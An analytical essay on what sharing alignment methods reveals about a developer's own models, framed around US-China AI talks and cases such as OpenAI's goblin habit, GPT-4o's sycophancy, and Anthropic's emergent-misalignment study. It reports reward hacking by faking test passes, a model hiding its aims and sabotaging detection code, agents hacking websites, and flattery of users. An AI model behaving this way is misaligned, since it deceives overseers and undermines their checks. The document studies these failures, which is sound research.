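# What disclosing alignment methods reveals about the discloser's own AI systems

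## Why rivals might share alignment methods, and what gets shared

An alignment method is a technique for making an AI system behave as its developers intend, or for checking that it does. Some methods change how developers train a model, while others test the finished model or monitor it in use. Companies and universities publish many of these methods, and researchers in competing firms and countries use them.

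A developer that shares an alignment method may also reveal something about its own systems. Developers often devise a method after one of their models has misbehaved, so a competent reader may be able to infer the fault from the fix, and then infer which tools found the fault, what the model was able to do, and when the work took place. Any developer with competitors has reason to ask how much a reader can learn this way and whether it would matter. The question matters most between the United States and China, whose governments want to cooperate against the dangers of AI while they compete to lead in it.

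### How developers shape a model's behaviour

The systems at issue are mostly large language models. A developer first trains such a model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it doesn't reliably answer questions, follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Later training, called post-training, teaches it to do these things. Usually, people or other models first write good answers, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model produces many outputs and a grader gives each one a score, called the reward signal. The grader may be a person, a program that tests code the model writes, or a second model. The training process then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, so that it produces high-scoring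 kinds of output more often.

The best-known alignment method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works with a second model. People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. The developer then trains a reward model, which assigns each answer a number r, so that the numbers fit the choices people made. In the usual version the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

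1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

which is one half when the two numbers are equal and approaches certainty as A pulls ahead. Finally the developer trains the language model to raise its average r, minus a penalty, β times a measure of how far the model has drifted from its starting point. The penalty keeps the model from wandering off into strange text that happens to score well. All of this is public. What a developer usually keeps to itself is the comparisons, the graders, the value of β and the record of what went wrong along the way.

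Problems arise because the reward signal is only a proxy for what the developer wants. Suppose a developer rewards a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests. Training then favours any program that passes, including one that looks up the expected answers and prints them without computing anything. Earning a high score this way, without doing the task the score was meant to measure, is called reward hacking. An engineer notices that the scores look too good, reads a sample of the programs and finds the trick. The team adds hidden tests, or a grader that marks such programs down, then trains again and checks whether the trick is gone or has only changed form. If the fix works, it is an alignment method that someone may want to publish.

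Many methods have this kind of history, because nobody can list in advance all the ways a model could earn reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, and because more capable models find exploits that weaker ones could not. But researchers also derive methods from theory, and they sometimes deliberately train a fault into a small model to study how to fix it.

### Why a developer might want its rival to have the method

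Competitors ordinarily keep useful techniques to themselves, but they might share alignment methods because a badly aligned system could do damage beyond the country that built it. A system that copies itself across networks, breaks into infrastructure or resists being switched off endangers everyone, including its developer's rivals, however careful they have been with their own models. Each developer therefore benefits when the others align their systems well.

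Something similar has already happened on a small scale. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the American company OpenAI acknowledged that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The article also quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says it is unclear how the American and Chinese governments would assure each other that no deliberate attack was under way if such agents got into either country's sensitive infrastructure. An alignment failure in one lab could therefore harm a rival state directly and also start a dispute that neither government wanted.

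*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) places this argument among the general reasons rival states cooperate on technology. States cooperate to manage dangers that none can manage alone, to make each other's conduct more predictable, as with the unarmed observation flights under the Open Skies Treaty, and to split costs, as on the International Space Station. A state with a lead may also give away a safety technology out of self-interest, as the United States did in the early 1960s with basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The paper's AI example is a technique that reliably lowers the risk of a system replicating and improving itself without human approval. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a state could share such a technique if doing so lowers the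 risk to the world as a whole and reveals no sensitive commercial or security information. The condition about sensitive information is hard to apply to a method that grew out of a developer's own failures.

US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent gave a similar reason in September 2026, saying that the US government wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats" and more transparency between the US and China (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*).

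The argument for sharing alignment methods applies better to accidents than to conflict. An alignment method helps a developer make a model do what that developer wants. A government that fears a rival's system running out of control therefore gains when the rival has the method, but one that mainly fears what the rival would order an obedient system to do may gain nothing, or lose. Sharing can also help a rival with more than safety. Bucknall and colleagues cite RLHF as a technique that improves a model's performance along with its safety.

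Meanwhile, scientists have been sharing without waiting for their governments. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers and stayed in first place afterwards. Their figures exclude 2023 and 2024, for which the data are incomplete. Most American papers on AI safety still have no foreign author.

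### From a bare idea to engineers at one table

A rival may receive anything from a single sentence about a method to a working relationship with the developer sharing it. The coding model that cheats on its tests is the example throughout.

Sharing only the idea behind a method, such as scoring a model's programs on tests it has never seen, reveals the least. A researcher can do this in a conference talk or over dinner. The recipient still has to do all the engineering, and learns little about the sender except that someone there thought the idea was worth mentioning.

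A paper with results adds evidence. It normally describes the model, gives the rate of cheating before and after the repair, compares the repair with alternatives and includes a few examples. Readers learn whether the method works, how well, and on what sort of system. A system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, discloses about as much, though it usually contains less about the method and more about the particular model.

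Code reveals more than a paper because it must specify dozens of small details that a paper can omit, such as how many outputs to sample for each task, how heavily to penalise suspected cheating, and when to stop. It may also contain traces of the developer's internal systems, such as the names of internal libraries or assumptions about the hardware.

Developers might also share training data and graders, which take much of the work of alignment to produce. For the coding model, the data might be thousands of programs, each labelled honest or cheating. The grader might be a written rubric and the model that applies it. Anyone who has both has something close to a list of what the developer has learned to look for.

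A recipient that has a trained model no longer depends on anyone's description. It can query the model as often as it likes and use the outputs to train a model of its own, a practice called distillation. If it also has the parameters, it can examine the model's internals and train it further. The recipient gets all the model's other capabilities along with its good behaviour. A developer that releases an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, makes this disclosure to all its rivals at once.

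Direct work between engineers reveals the most. A visiting engineer can ask why the team chose one grader over another, what it tried and dropped, and whether the repair still worked on the next model, and often no document contains the answers. Reviewers can read a paper or code before it is shared, but they cannot vet a conversation before it happens. Bucknall and colleagues make a related distinction between coordination, in which parties pursue an agreed goal separately, and collaboration, in which they do the work jointly. A government can send a rival a paper or a data set without any joint work, but it is collaborating once their engineers work together.

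This order is only a rule of thumb. A toy model built to demonstrate a fault may reveal less than one candid paragraph about a company's flagship system. Still, the disclosures that would help a rival's engineers most are generally those that would reveal most about the sender.

Rivals could learn four things about a developer that shares its methods: how its models have failed, which tools it uses to train and inspect them, what the models can do, and when it built them. A single paper on the coding model could reveal all four. The repair suggests that some model cheated on its tests. A remark that a monitor caught the cheating during training reveals that the developer has such a monitor. If the model had to find and decode a hidden file to cheat, it was able to do that. A result on an unannounced model shows that the model existed at the time of the experiment.

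### What research on cooperation between rivals covers

Bucknall and colleagues, 22 researchers in all, many at Oxford, offer a framework for judging which exchanges on AI safety carry acceptable risk for a state. They name four risks. Joint work might advance the global frontier of AI capabilities, including harmful ones, because research that makes a system safer can also make it more capable or easier to deploy. It might also improve the rival's strategic capabilities relative to the leader's, expose sensitive information about strategic technology, or give a hostile partner an opening to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor (a hidden weakness) in software that both sides use. They then assess four areas of technical work against these risks.

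| Area | What it covers | Main worries | Judgement of Bucknall and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to confirm a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security; a partner may build in a way to feign compliance | Less challenging |
| Protocols | Agreed procedures and standards, such as company safety frameworks or a common definition of an AI incident | States and firms may bend the standards to their own interests | Less challenging |
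| Infrastructure | Shared computing clusters and software for safety research | General-purpose tools also serve capability research; a partner may tamper with them | More challenging |
| Evaluation | Benchmarks and other tests of what a model can and will do | Techniques that draw out a model's best performance also improve it; some tests need secret knowledge | More challenging |

These judgements rest on reasoning, not experiments or measurements, and the paper does not weigh each area's benefits against its risks. Protocols seem safe to share because they mostly record what all parties already know, so little can leak. Verification can also be safe because the parties can limit a check to a claim that has already been made, much as the Open Skies Treaty allowed only certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Evaluation is harder to share safely because a tester has to get the best performance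 out of a model to find the worst it can do, and the tester's technique may then be useful to anyone. Bucknall and colleagues note that the instruction to "think step by step" markedly improved language models on many tasks, and that some developers now build it into their reasoning models.

Alignment training is not among the four areas. Evaluation overlaps with alignment in the broad sense, since a test for misbehaviour checks whether a model does what its developers intend, and under infrastructure the paper briefly considers systems that monitor and control other models. But the paper mentions training a model to behave better only in passing, though this is the half of the subject that most directly involves a developer's own failures. It notes that RLHF can raise capability and that models trained with it are still vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore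 its restrictions.

The risk of exposing sensitive information is also narrower than its name suggests. Bucknall and colleagues define it by overlap with other, "(non-AI)" strategic technology. Their example is a joint study of how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure, which could oblige that country to describe the infrastructure to its rival. Under this definition, a company that reveals its best model's habit of cheating on tests has not exposed sensitive information. The risk of strengthening a rival is closer to this case, but it concerns what the rival becomes able to do, not what it learns about the company. Bucknall and colleagues do recognise secrets about AI itself elsewhere in the paper. They insist that the measures a developer uses to protect its model's parameters must stay confidential, and they recommend foundational research on evaluation partly because it is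 less likely to leak information about current AI systems. They do not ask what more applied work would leak. They don't present their lists of risks and areas as complete, so the omission is not a mistake, but it leaves largely open what an alignment method reveals about its maker.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI during Donald Trump's visit to China in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping established the dialogue at a summit in Washington in September and agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced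 models before their release", as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and for keeping it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), carried from Reuters, reports an interview in which Bessent said the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He also argued that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

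None of these accounts mentions a transfer of alignment methods, but the governments may still have agreed to one. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the understanding on military AI did not appear in any written statement after the talks either. Bessent announced only an expectation, and it concerned testing rather than training. If "best practices" means general guidance on when and how to test a model, the exchange would resemble the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues consider fairly safe. Sharing the tests themselves would move the exchange into evaluation, which they consider harder. It would also reveal something about the sender, since developers tend to write tests for the failures they have seen or have reason to fear.

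## How a published fix points to the failure behind it

In April 2026 OpenAI published the code of Codex CLI, an assistant that writes and runs programs from the command line. Codex sends each request to one of OpenAI's language models along with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads first. According to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'* (2026), the system prompt for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest model at the time, barred it from mentioning "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or any other creature that had no clear bearing on the user's question. The rule appeared twice in a prompt of about 3,500 words.

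OpenAI gave its reasons for the fix on 29 April, in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Outsiders had already had the fix for about a week without the explanation, so what they inferred can be checked against the company's account.

### What readers could learn from the rule alone

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, reasoned in a 28 April post that developers usually keep system prompts as short as they can, so without the rule the model would presumably mention goblins a lot. The post appears in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*.

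Anyone outside OpenAI with enough of GPT-5.5's output could confirm its habit of using words like "goblin". Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that Barron Roth, a Google employee, searched his chats with assistants running on GPT-5.5. At least one of them had used "goblin" several times in a single day, apparently in place of a word like "thingy". Nick Pash, who works on Codex at OpenAI, replied to Roth that this was "indeed one of the reasons" for the rule. Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different models, plotted how often successive GPT models had used such words. Its version of GPT-5.5 ran without the rule, according to Arena's statement in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

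Some readers still doubted that the rule was meant to correct a real habit. Gizmodo considered whether the creatures were canary words, planted in the prompt to expose attempts to tamper with it, but thought that such words would be more random. Others suspected a publicity stunt, which Pash denied. One commenter on LessWrong suggested that a tester had seen the model call software bugs "gremlins", not known that engineers have long used the word this way, and banned a range of similar creatures to be safe. Another thought that a language model might have written the list. OpenAI's explanation later showed that the list could be taken literally. The company had searched its training data and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics alongside goblins and gremlins, and those are exactly the six creatures in the rule. It had also checked frogs, but most mentions of them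 were legitimate.

The trouble began earlier than the rule suggested. The same file held instructions for earlier models, none of which mentioned goblins, and Ars Technica mistakenly took this as a sign that the problem was new. *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, posted by pants2 on Hacker News some weeks earlier, had complained that the previous model used the word in almost every conversation. OpenAI traced the habit to GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, and allowed that it might be older. Ace Linguist (2026) found goblins and gremlins appearing in earnest in personal chats from late March 2025, though that is one user's search, and it is unclear which model wrote some of those replies. Comparing the instructions for successive models shows when the fix was added, but the failure may have begun much earlier.

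OpenAI had also taken a different public step against the goblins when it withdrew ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality in March. In the release note of 17 March, as copied in devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said that the change would "simplify options and improve response quality". Six weeks later it described the withdrawal as part of how it ended the goblins. Nobody could have inferred the failure from the release note, because a company might drop an option for many reasons, whereas it would have hardly any reason to forbid a programming assistant to mention pigeons.

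### What the explanation added

OpenAI first looked into ChatGPT's use of "goblin" and "gremlin" after releasing GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was oddly familiar with them and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the two words a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming, but the words became more common after GPT-5.4 came out, and OpenAI investigated again.

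This time it broke down the traffic by personality. Choosing Nerdy added a system prompt instructing the model to be a playful, wise mentor who was enthusiastic about science and didn't take itself too seriously. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions of the word as any other response (66.7/2.5, divided by 33.3/97.5).

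The prompt could explain part of this, since it asked for whimsy. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI used Codex to compare the model's attempts at the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward signal that stood out was the score meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. It was higher for attempts with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. The company had meant to reward a playful style, but creature words had become an easy way to raise the score.

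The Nerdy reward did not by itself explain why goblins turned up in ordinary conversations, because OpenAI had applied it only when the Nerdy prompt was present. The company tracked the words during training and found that their use rose by nearly the same proportion with the prompt and without it. It concluded that the habit had spread from responses with the prompt to responses without it. It also described a loop that would strengthen the habit. Some high-reward outputs contained the words, OpenAI reused outputs from reinforcement learning as examples for its models to imitate, and a model trained on those examples used the words more readily. A search of the examples used for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins.

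The parallel rise is only suggestive, since a second reward with the same bias would produce a similar pattern. But GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality, as one would expect if the habit had got into the training examples.

OpenAI removed the biased reward and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. These fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause. Employees testing the model in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added the rule to the prompt as a stopgap.

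A competitor could learn from the rule that GPT-5.5 had a strange habit. The explanation also revealed that OpenAI trained a personality with its own reward signal and recycled outputs from reinforcement learning into later training, and that its researchers used Codex to audit training runs and could track how often a single word appeared during training under different prompts.

### How close the guesses came

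Many people had tried to explain the goblins before OpenAI did. Most of the guesses below come from *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* and its comments, or from the replies to pants2.

| Guess | Who made it | Comparison with OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| A few human raters loved goblin imagery, and training exaggerated their influence | Scott Alexander, a blogger | Right that training had over-rewarded a trick of style. OpenAI blamed the Nerdy reward and did not say that human raters were involved |
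| Heavy training on programming problems, where engineers talk of "cursed" behaviour | Andy Ayrey, on X | Wrong source: the reward came from a chat personality |
| A safe way for the model to reason about its own reward hacking | qorprate, on X | Nothing in the account supports it |
| "Gremlin" and similar words pack a lot of meaning into little space | HPSimulator, on Hacker News | Might help explain the appeal of such metaphors, but not their concentration in one personality |
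| A deliberate watermark, set too strong | muzani, on Hacker News | Wrong: OpenAI had not intended the habit |
| Deliberate imitation of humour from the website Tumblr | Ace Linguist, at first | Wrong about the intention. OpenAI also argued that a general internet fashion would have spread more evenly |

Alexander came closest, identifying the stage of training and roughly the mechanism from public evidence. A competitor's engineers could have done the same. Nobody in the table named the Nerdy personality, although before it was withdrawn anyone could have selected each personality in turn and counted the mentions of goblins. With a difference of 78 to 1, a modest number of conversations might have been enough to identify it.

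OpenAI put the rule in a programming tool, which probably misled several people into looking for a cause in programming. One LessWrong commenter blamed a fault in the environment where Codex ran in late 2025. A fix shows where a developer chose to suppress a symptom, which may be far from where it arose.

A small experiment in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* also suggested the wrong cause. The author asked five GPT models short questions, ten times each, with and without the Codex instructions. Without those instructions, GPT-5.5 chose "giraffe" every time it was asked for a creature beginning with G. When asked for a favourite word that begins with g and ends with n, it chose "garden" nine times, while the older GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times. The author took this as evidence that human-feedback training was not the cause, and leaned towards blaming a state that programming tasks sometimes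 brought on. But the questions called for one-word answers or a topic of conversation, and OpenAI had found the habit in metaphors. A commenter who had set GPT-5.5 to use a wry sense of humour reported goblins in every other reply. A competitor testing for a suspected failure has to reproduce the conditions in which it occurs, and the fix alone may not reveal them.

### What the case reveals about dates

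OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 began training before the company had found the cause, but it did not say when it found the cause, so the remark does not establish exactly when training began. The link to the Nerdy personality emerged after the release of GPT-5.4, and OpenAI withdrew the personality in mid-March. If it did so because it had found the biased reward, then GPT-5.5 began training before mid-March. If it withdrew the personality on suspicion and traced the reward later, we can conclude only that training began before some date in March or April.

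Competitors already knew almost as much from public sources. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) announced the model's release on 23 April, and a large model takes far longer than a few days to train and test. In late March, The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* relayed a report that OpenAI had finished the first stage of training a model codenamed Spud. On the day of the release, Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) identified Spud as GPT-5.5. A reader of all three would conclude that training had begun well before late March. At most, OpenAI's remark moves the latest possible start date a week or two earlier. OpenAI did not say how much earlier training began, or whether "training" meant the first stage or only post-training, the stage that introduced the goblins.

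The order of events is more informative than any date. OpenAI noticed the habit in November but didn't find its cause until March at the earliest. By then it had released another model with the same habit and may have begun training the next. It then patched that next model with an instruction and released it. A competitor could use this as a rough measure of how quickly OpenAI diagnoses a minor fault, but not of how it handles a serious one, because for part of that time OpenAI didn't think the goblins were worth pursuing.

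### What stayed hidden

OpenAI described the Nerdy reward's effect but did not publish the criteria behind the score or say whether people or a model applied them. It quoted the Nerdy prompt with marked gaps. It said the investigation had produced new tools for auditing models but did not describe them, or say whether the audit had found other rewards with unwanted biases. A competitor could not rebuild the reward, the training data or the audit from the post.

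Readers can still learn a little more from a precise figure than from the sentence around it. The smallest number of datasets that could give 76.2%, after ordinary rounding, is 21, with 16 showing the bias. A reader can therefore work out that OpenAI audited at least 21 datasets, though this fact is of little use to anyone.

### When a fix is good evidence of a failure

Simon Willison, a programmer who studies published system prompts, had described the general inference a year earlier in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025). He observed that a warning sign suggests somebody once did what it forbids, and that a system prompt often amounts to a list of what the model did before its developer told it to stop. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main American competitors, makes the Claude models and publishes many of their system prompts. Willison has since arranged these prompts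 as a history of changes, so readers can see which lines Anthropic added or removed between versions of Claude and treat the added lines as possible new fixes.

How much an instruction reveals depends on how much harm the failure would do. Suppose an instruction puts a burden c on the developer per conversation, through computing and the risk of distracting the model, and prevents a failure that would otherwise occur in a fraction p of conversations and do harm h each time. A developer that weighs these things adds the instruction if p × h is greater than c, so a reader who sees it can conclude that the developer believed p was greater than c/h.

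A stray mention of goblins does little harm, so OpenAI must have expected such mentions fairly often. If the rule's burden per conversation, c, is 0.1 and the harm from each failure, h, is 5, the failure has to occur in more than 2% of conversations to justify the rule. But the Codex instructions also forbade commands such as "git reset --hard", which can erase a programmer's recent work, unless the user had clearly asked for them. If losing that work does harm of 10,000, the rule is worth having even if the failure would occur in only one conversation in 100,000, so a careful engineer might well write it before any model had made the mistake.

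Instructions and other fixes are therefore better evidence of minor failures than of serious ones. This limits what a rival can learn, because it would most like to know about the serious failures. The inference also depends on someone having considered whether each line was worth including. If a model drafted the prompt, or an engineer copied it from an older product, a line may not be a response to any failure.

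### A failure made on purpose

The goblins spread from a narrow reward into behaviour that nobody had rewarded. Five months earlier, Anthropic researchers had studied a far more serious version of the same process, involving a failure they had partly created themselves. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025) examined how else a model changes when it learns to cheat on programming tasks.

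The researchers started with a model that had only been pretrained on text. In one version of the experiment, they trained it further on invented documents that described ways to cheat, and in another they described the cheats in its prompt. One cheat was to end a test program early with a success signal, so that the grader recorded a pass even though no test had succeeded. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on real programming tasks that Anthropic had used to train Claude, choosing tasks they knew were vulnerable to such cheats.

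The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways they had not rewarded. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned in half of its responses about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. When they had it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. It also cooperated with fictional malicious actors. This is called emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds.

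Ordinary safety training, using RLHF on prompts that resembled chats, made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools. Three measures worked better: preventing the model from cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. With inoculation prompting, the model cheated in over 99% of cases, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90%. The researchers' explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions learns to associate cheating with being misaligned and generalises from this, while a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn that association.

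Despite the phrase "production RL" in its title, the paper does not show that a released Claude model sabotaged code. The researchers trained a separate model on tasks they had selected as vulnerable, and gave it information on how to cheat. But the tasks were real, so a competitor learns that some of the graders Anthropic used to train Claude could be fooled, and that Anthropic knew which ones. Anthropic also said it had begun using inoculation prompting in training Claude. This suggests that it expected some cheating to get past its other defences, though it does not show how much, or whether any released model had become misaligned as a result.

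### Observed, anticipated, induced and shared failures

A method may address a failure that its developer observed in a model it was building or selling, as with the goblins. The developer may instead have anticipated the failure and acted before it occurred, which could be true of the rule against erasing work. It may have induced the failure to study it, as Anthropic's researchers did. Or the failure may be one that most developers' models share. O'Reilly's *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt* gives the example of Anthropic instructing Claude to number each item when asked to count letters or words, because language models in general are bad at counting. The Codex prompt likewise told the model to avoid emojis and em dashes, which Slashdot readers recognised as a common mark of machine-written text.

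A rival learns directly what went wrong in the discloser's own models only from an observed failure, and even then learns little if other developers share the failure. The categories overlap in other ways too. Anthropic induced emergent misalignment in its experiment, but the weak graders that made it possible were real, and any developer that rewards programs for passing tests may have weak graders too. The goblin tic was specific to OpenAI, but any company that trains on its models' outputs could be spreading a tic of its own.

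The oddness of a failure is the best sign that the developer observed it rather than anticipated it. People anticipate failures they can imagine, and nobody would expect a programming assistant to keep mentioning pigeons. Figures from live use, customer complaints and a series of dated releases also suggest that the failure was observed. So does a hurried remedy, such as repeating a rule in a prompt when a change in training would fix the problem more thoroughly.

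If a developer only anticipated a failure, the published fix will probably use general wording, address a harm serious enough to justify precautions even at very low odds, and not say how often the failure occurred before the fix. These signs aren't conclusive, because a developer that has had a serious accident may publish the precaution without disclosing the accident, and the text could then be identical to one written before any accident.

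Researchers who induce a failure normally describe how they did it, because other scientists could not interpret the result otherwise. The signs of an induced failure are invented training documents, a model with no product name, and a comparison model trained without the fault. But an induced failure may copy one the company has already observed. A company that has seen its flagship model cheat can recreate the cheating in a smaller model and publish only that experiment. Its account would be accurate, but a reader who concluded that the company had never had the problem would be wrong. The choice of which failure to induce is a clue to what the company has seen, particularly when the researchers use real tasks or study a very specific trick.

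A rival can check whether a failure is shared by running the same test on its own models and on open-weight models from several other developers. If most of them fail, the method reveals little about the discloser that the rival would not have assumed anyway. If none do, the failure may come from something particular to the discloser's training. The rival should first make sure that its test could have found the failure, since the one-word questions about goblins, for example, would have missed it in GPT-5.5.

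These checks depend on how much is disclosed. If a paper reports results, readers can usually tell whether the failure was induced or observed, and code or data may show which product the fix was for. A single sentence about a method could fit any of the four kinds of failure, and readers have little way to find out which.

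## What a method shows about training and internal tools

Competitors can learn something about how a developer trains its models from its description of an alignment method, because the developer can't explain how to fix a model without explaining some of its training. This is true even if competitors can't tell whether the developer observed the failure or induced it.

If a developer publishes the details of how it used RLHF to make its model flatter people less, a competitor can learn from the reward signals which qualities the developer scores and, if the details include the weights of those signals, which quality takes priority when two conflict. The training tasks, in this case the prompts the model answers, suggest which uses the developer cares about and where it expects problems. If a model does the grading, a competitor that knows which model it is and what instructions it was given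 can copy the grader or look for grading mistakes that the trained model may have learned to exploit. The source of the data shows whether the developer depends on paid raters, its own users or another model.

The order of the training stages shows when the developer tries to instil the behaviour and which later stage might undo it. The auditing tools show what the developer can detect, and sometimes what it can't. A competitor can use the computing cost to estimate how many attempts the developer could afford and how much it would cost to repeat the work.

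Few publications cover all of this. OpenAI has published an unusually frank account of its reward signals and pre-release checks. A paper from Anthropic reveals a lot about the company's research tools but much less about how it trains its products.

### OpenAI's account of the flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this habit of telling people what they want to hear "sycophancy". OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

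OpenAI first explained GPT-4o's sycophancy by saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Willison (2025) thought this lacked detail, but he welcomed the longer account that OpenAI published on 2 May and compared it to the report engineers write after an outage.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training an update by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The signals measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, and whether users like them. Engineers test many small changes separately and then combine them into one model.

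The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If user feedback has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the honest answer leads by

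0.2 − 0.6w,

so training favours flattery once w is above one third. At w = 0.2 the honest answer still leads by 0.08. Now suppose a second change favours flattery by 0.1. The honest answer would survive either change alone, but with both the flattering answer leads by 0.02.

A competitor learns that user ratings can overwhelm other signals, but it cannot copy the mixture because OpenAI did not publish the weights or say what the primary signal measures. It would also need the ratings, and few rivals could collect feedback on ChatGPT's scale. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the original version of its first explanation.

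OpenAI's account of its checks is more revealing. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally gave good results, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users, which was not the problem here. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, yet the release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

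A competitor can learn from OpenAI's post which checks the company ran before a release and which of them could block it. Tests for hallucination and deception, for instance, had mostly been used to track progress. A competitor could hardly have worked this out by talking to ChatGPT. But such knowledge goes out of date. OpenAI said in the same post that it was adding tests for sycophancy and would let behaviour problems block a launch.

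### Anthropic's automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*), tested whether AI agents could do alignment research. They gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to reduce, one at a time, in small open-weight models from other developers.

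| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model the agents trained |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes otherwise | Qwen3.5-2B (Alibaba) |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in an adversarial disguise | Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it is processing | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) |
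| Deception | Under pressure, states what it elsewhere treats as false | Gemma-2-2B (Google) |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B (Allen Institute for AI) |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
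| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B |

The list of failures reveals almost nothing about Anthropic's own models. The failures are widely studied and have public benchmarks, and for each one the researchers picked a usable open model with plenty of room to improve.

Four agents first surveyed the published research on a failure. Five others then worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked. A monitoring model read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the result.

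The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would therefore score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 40%.

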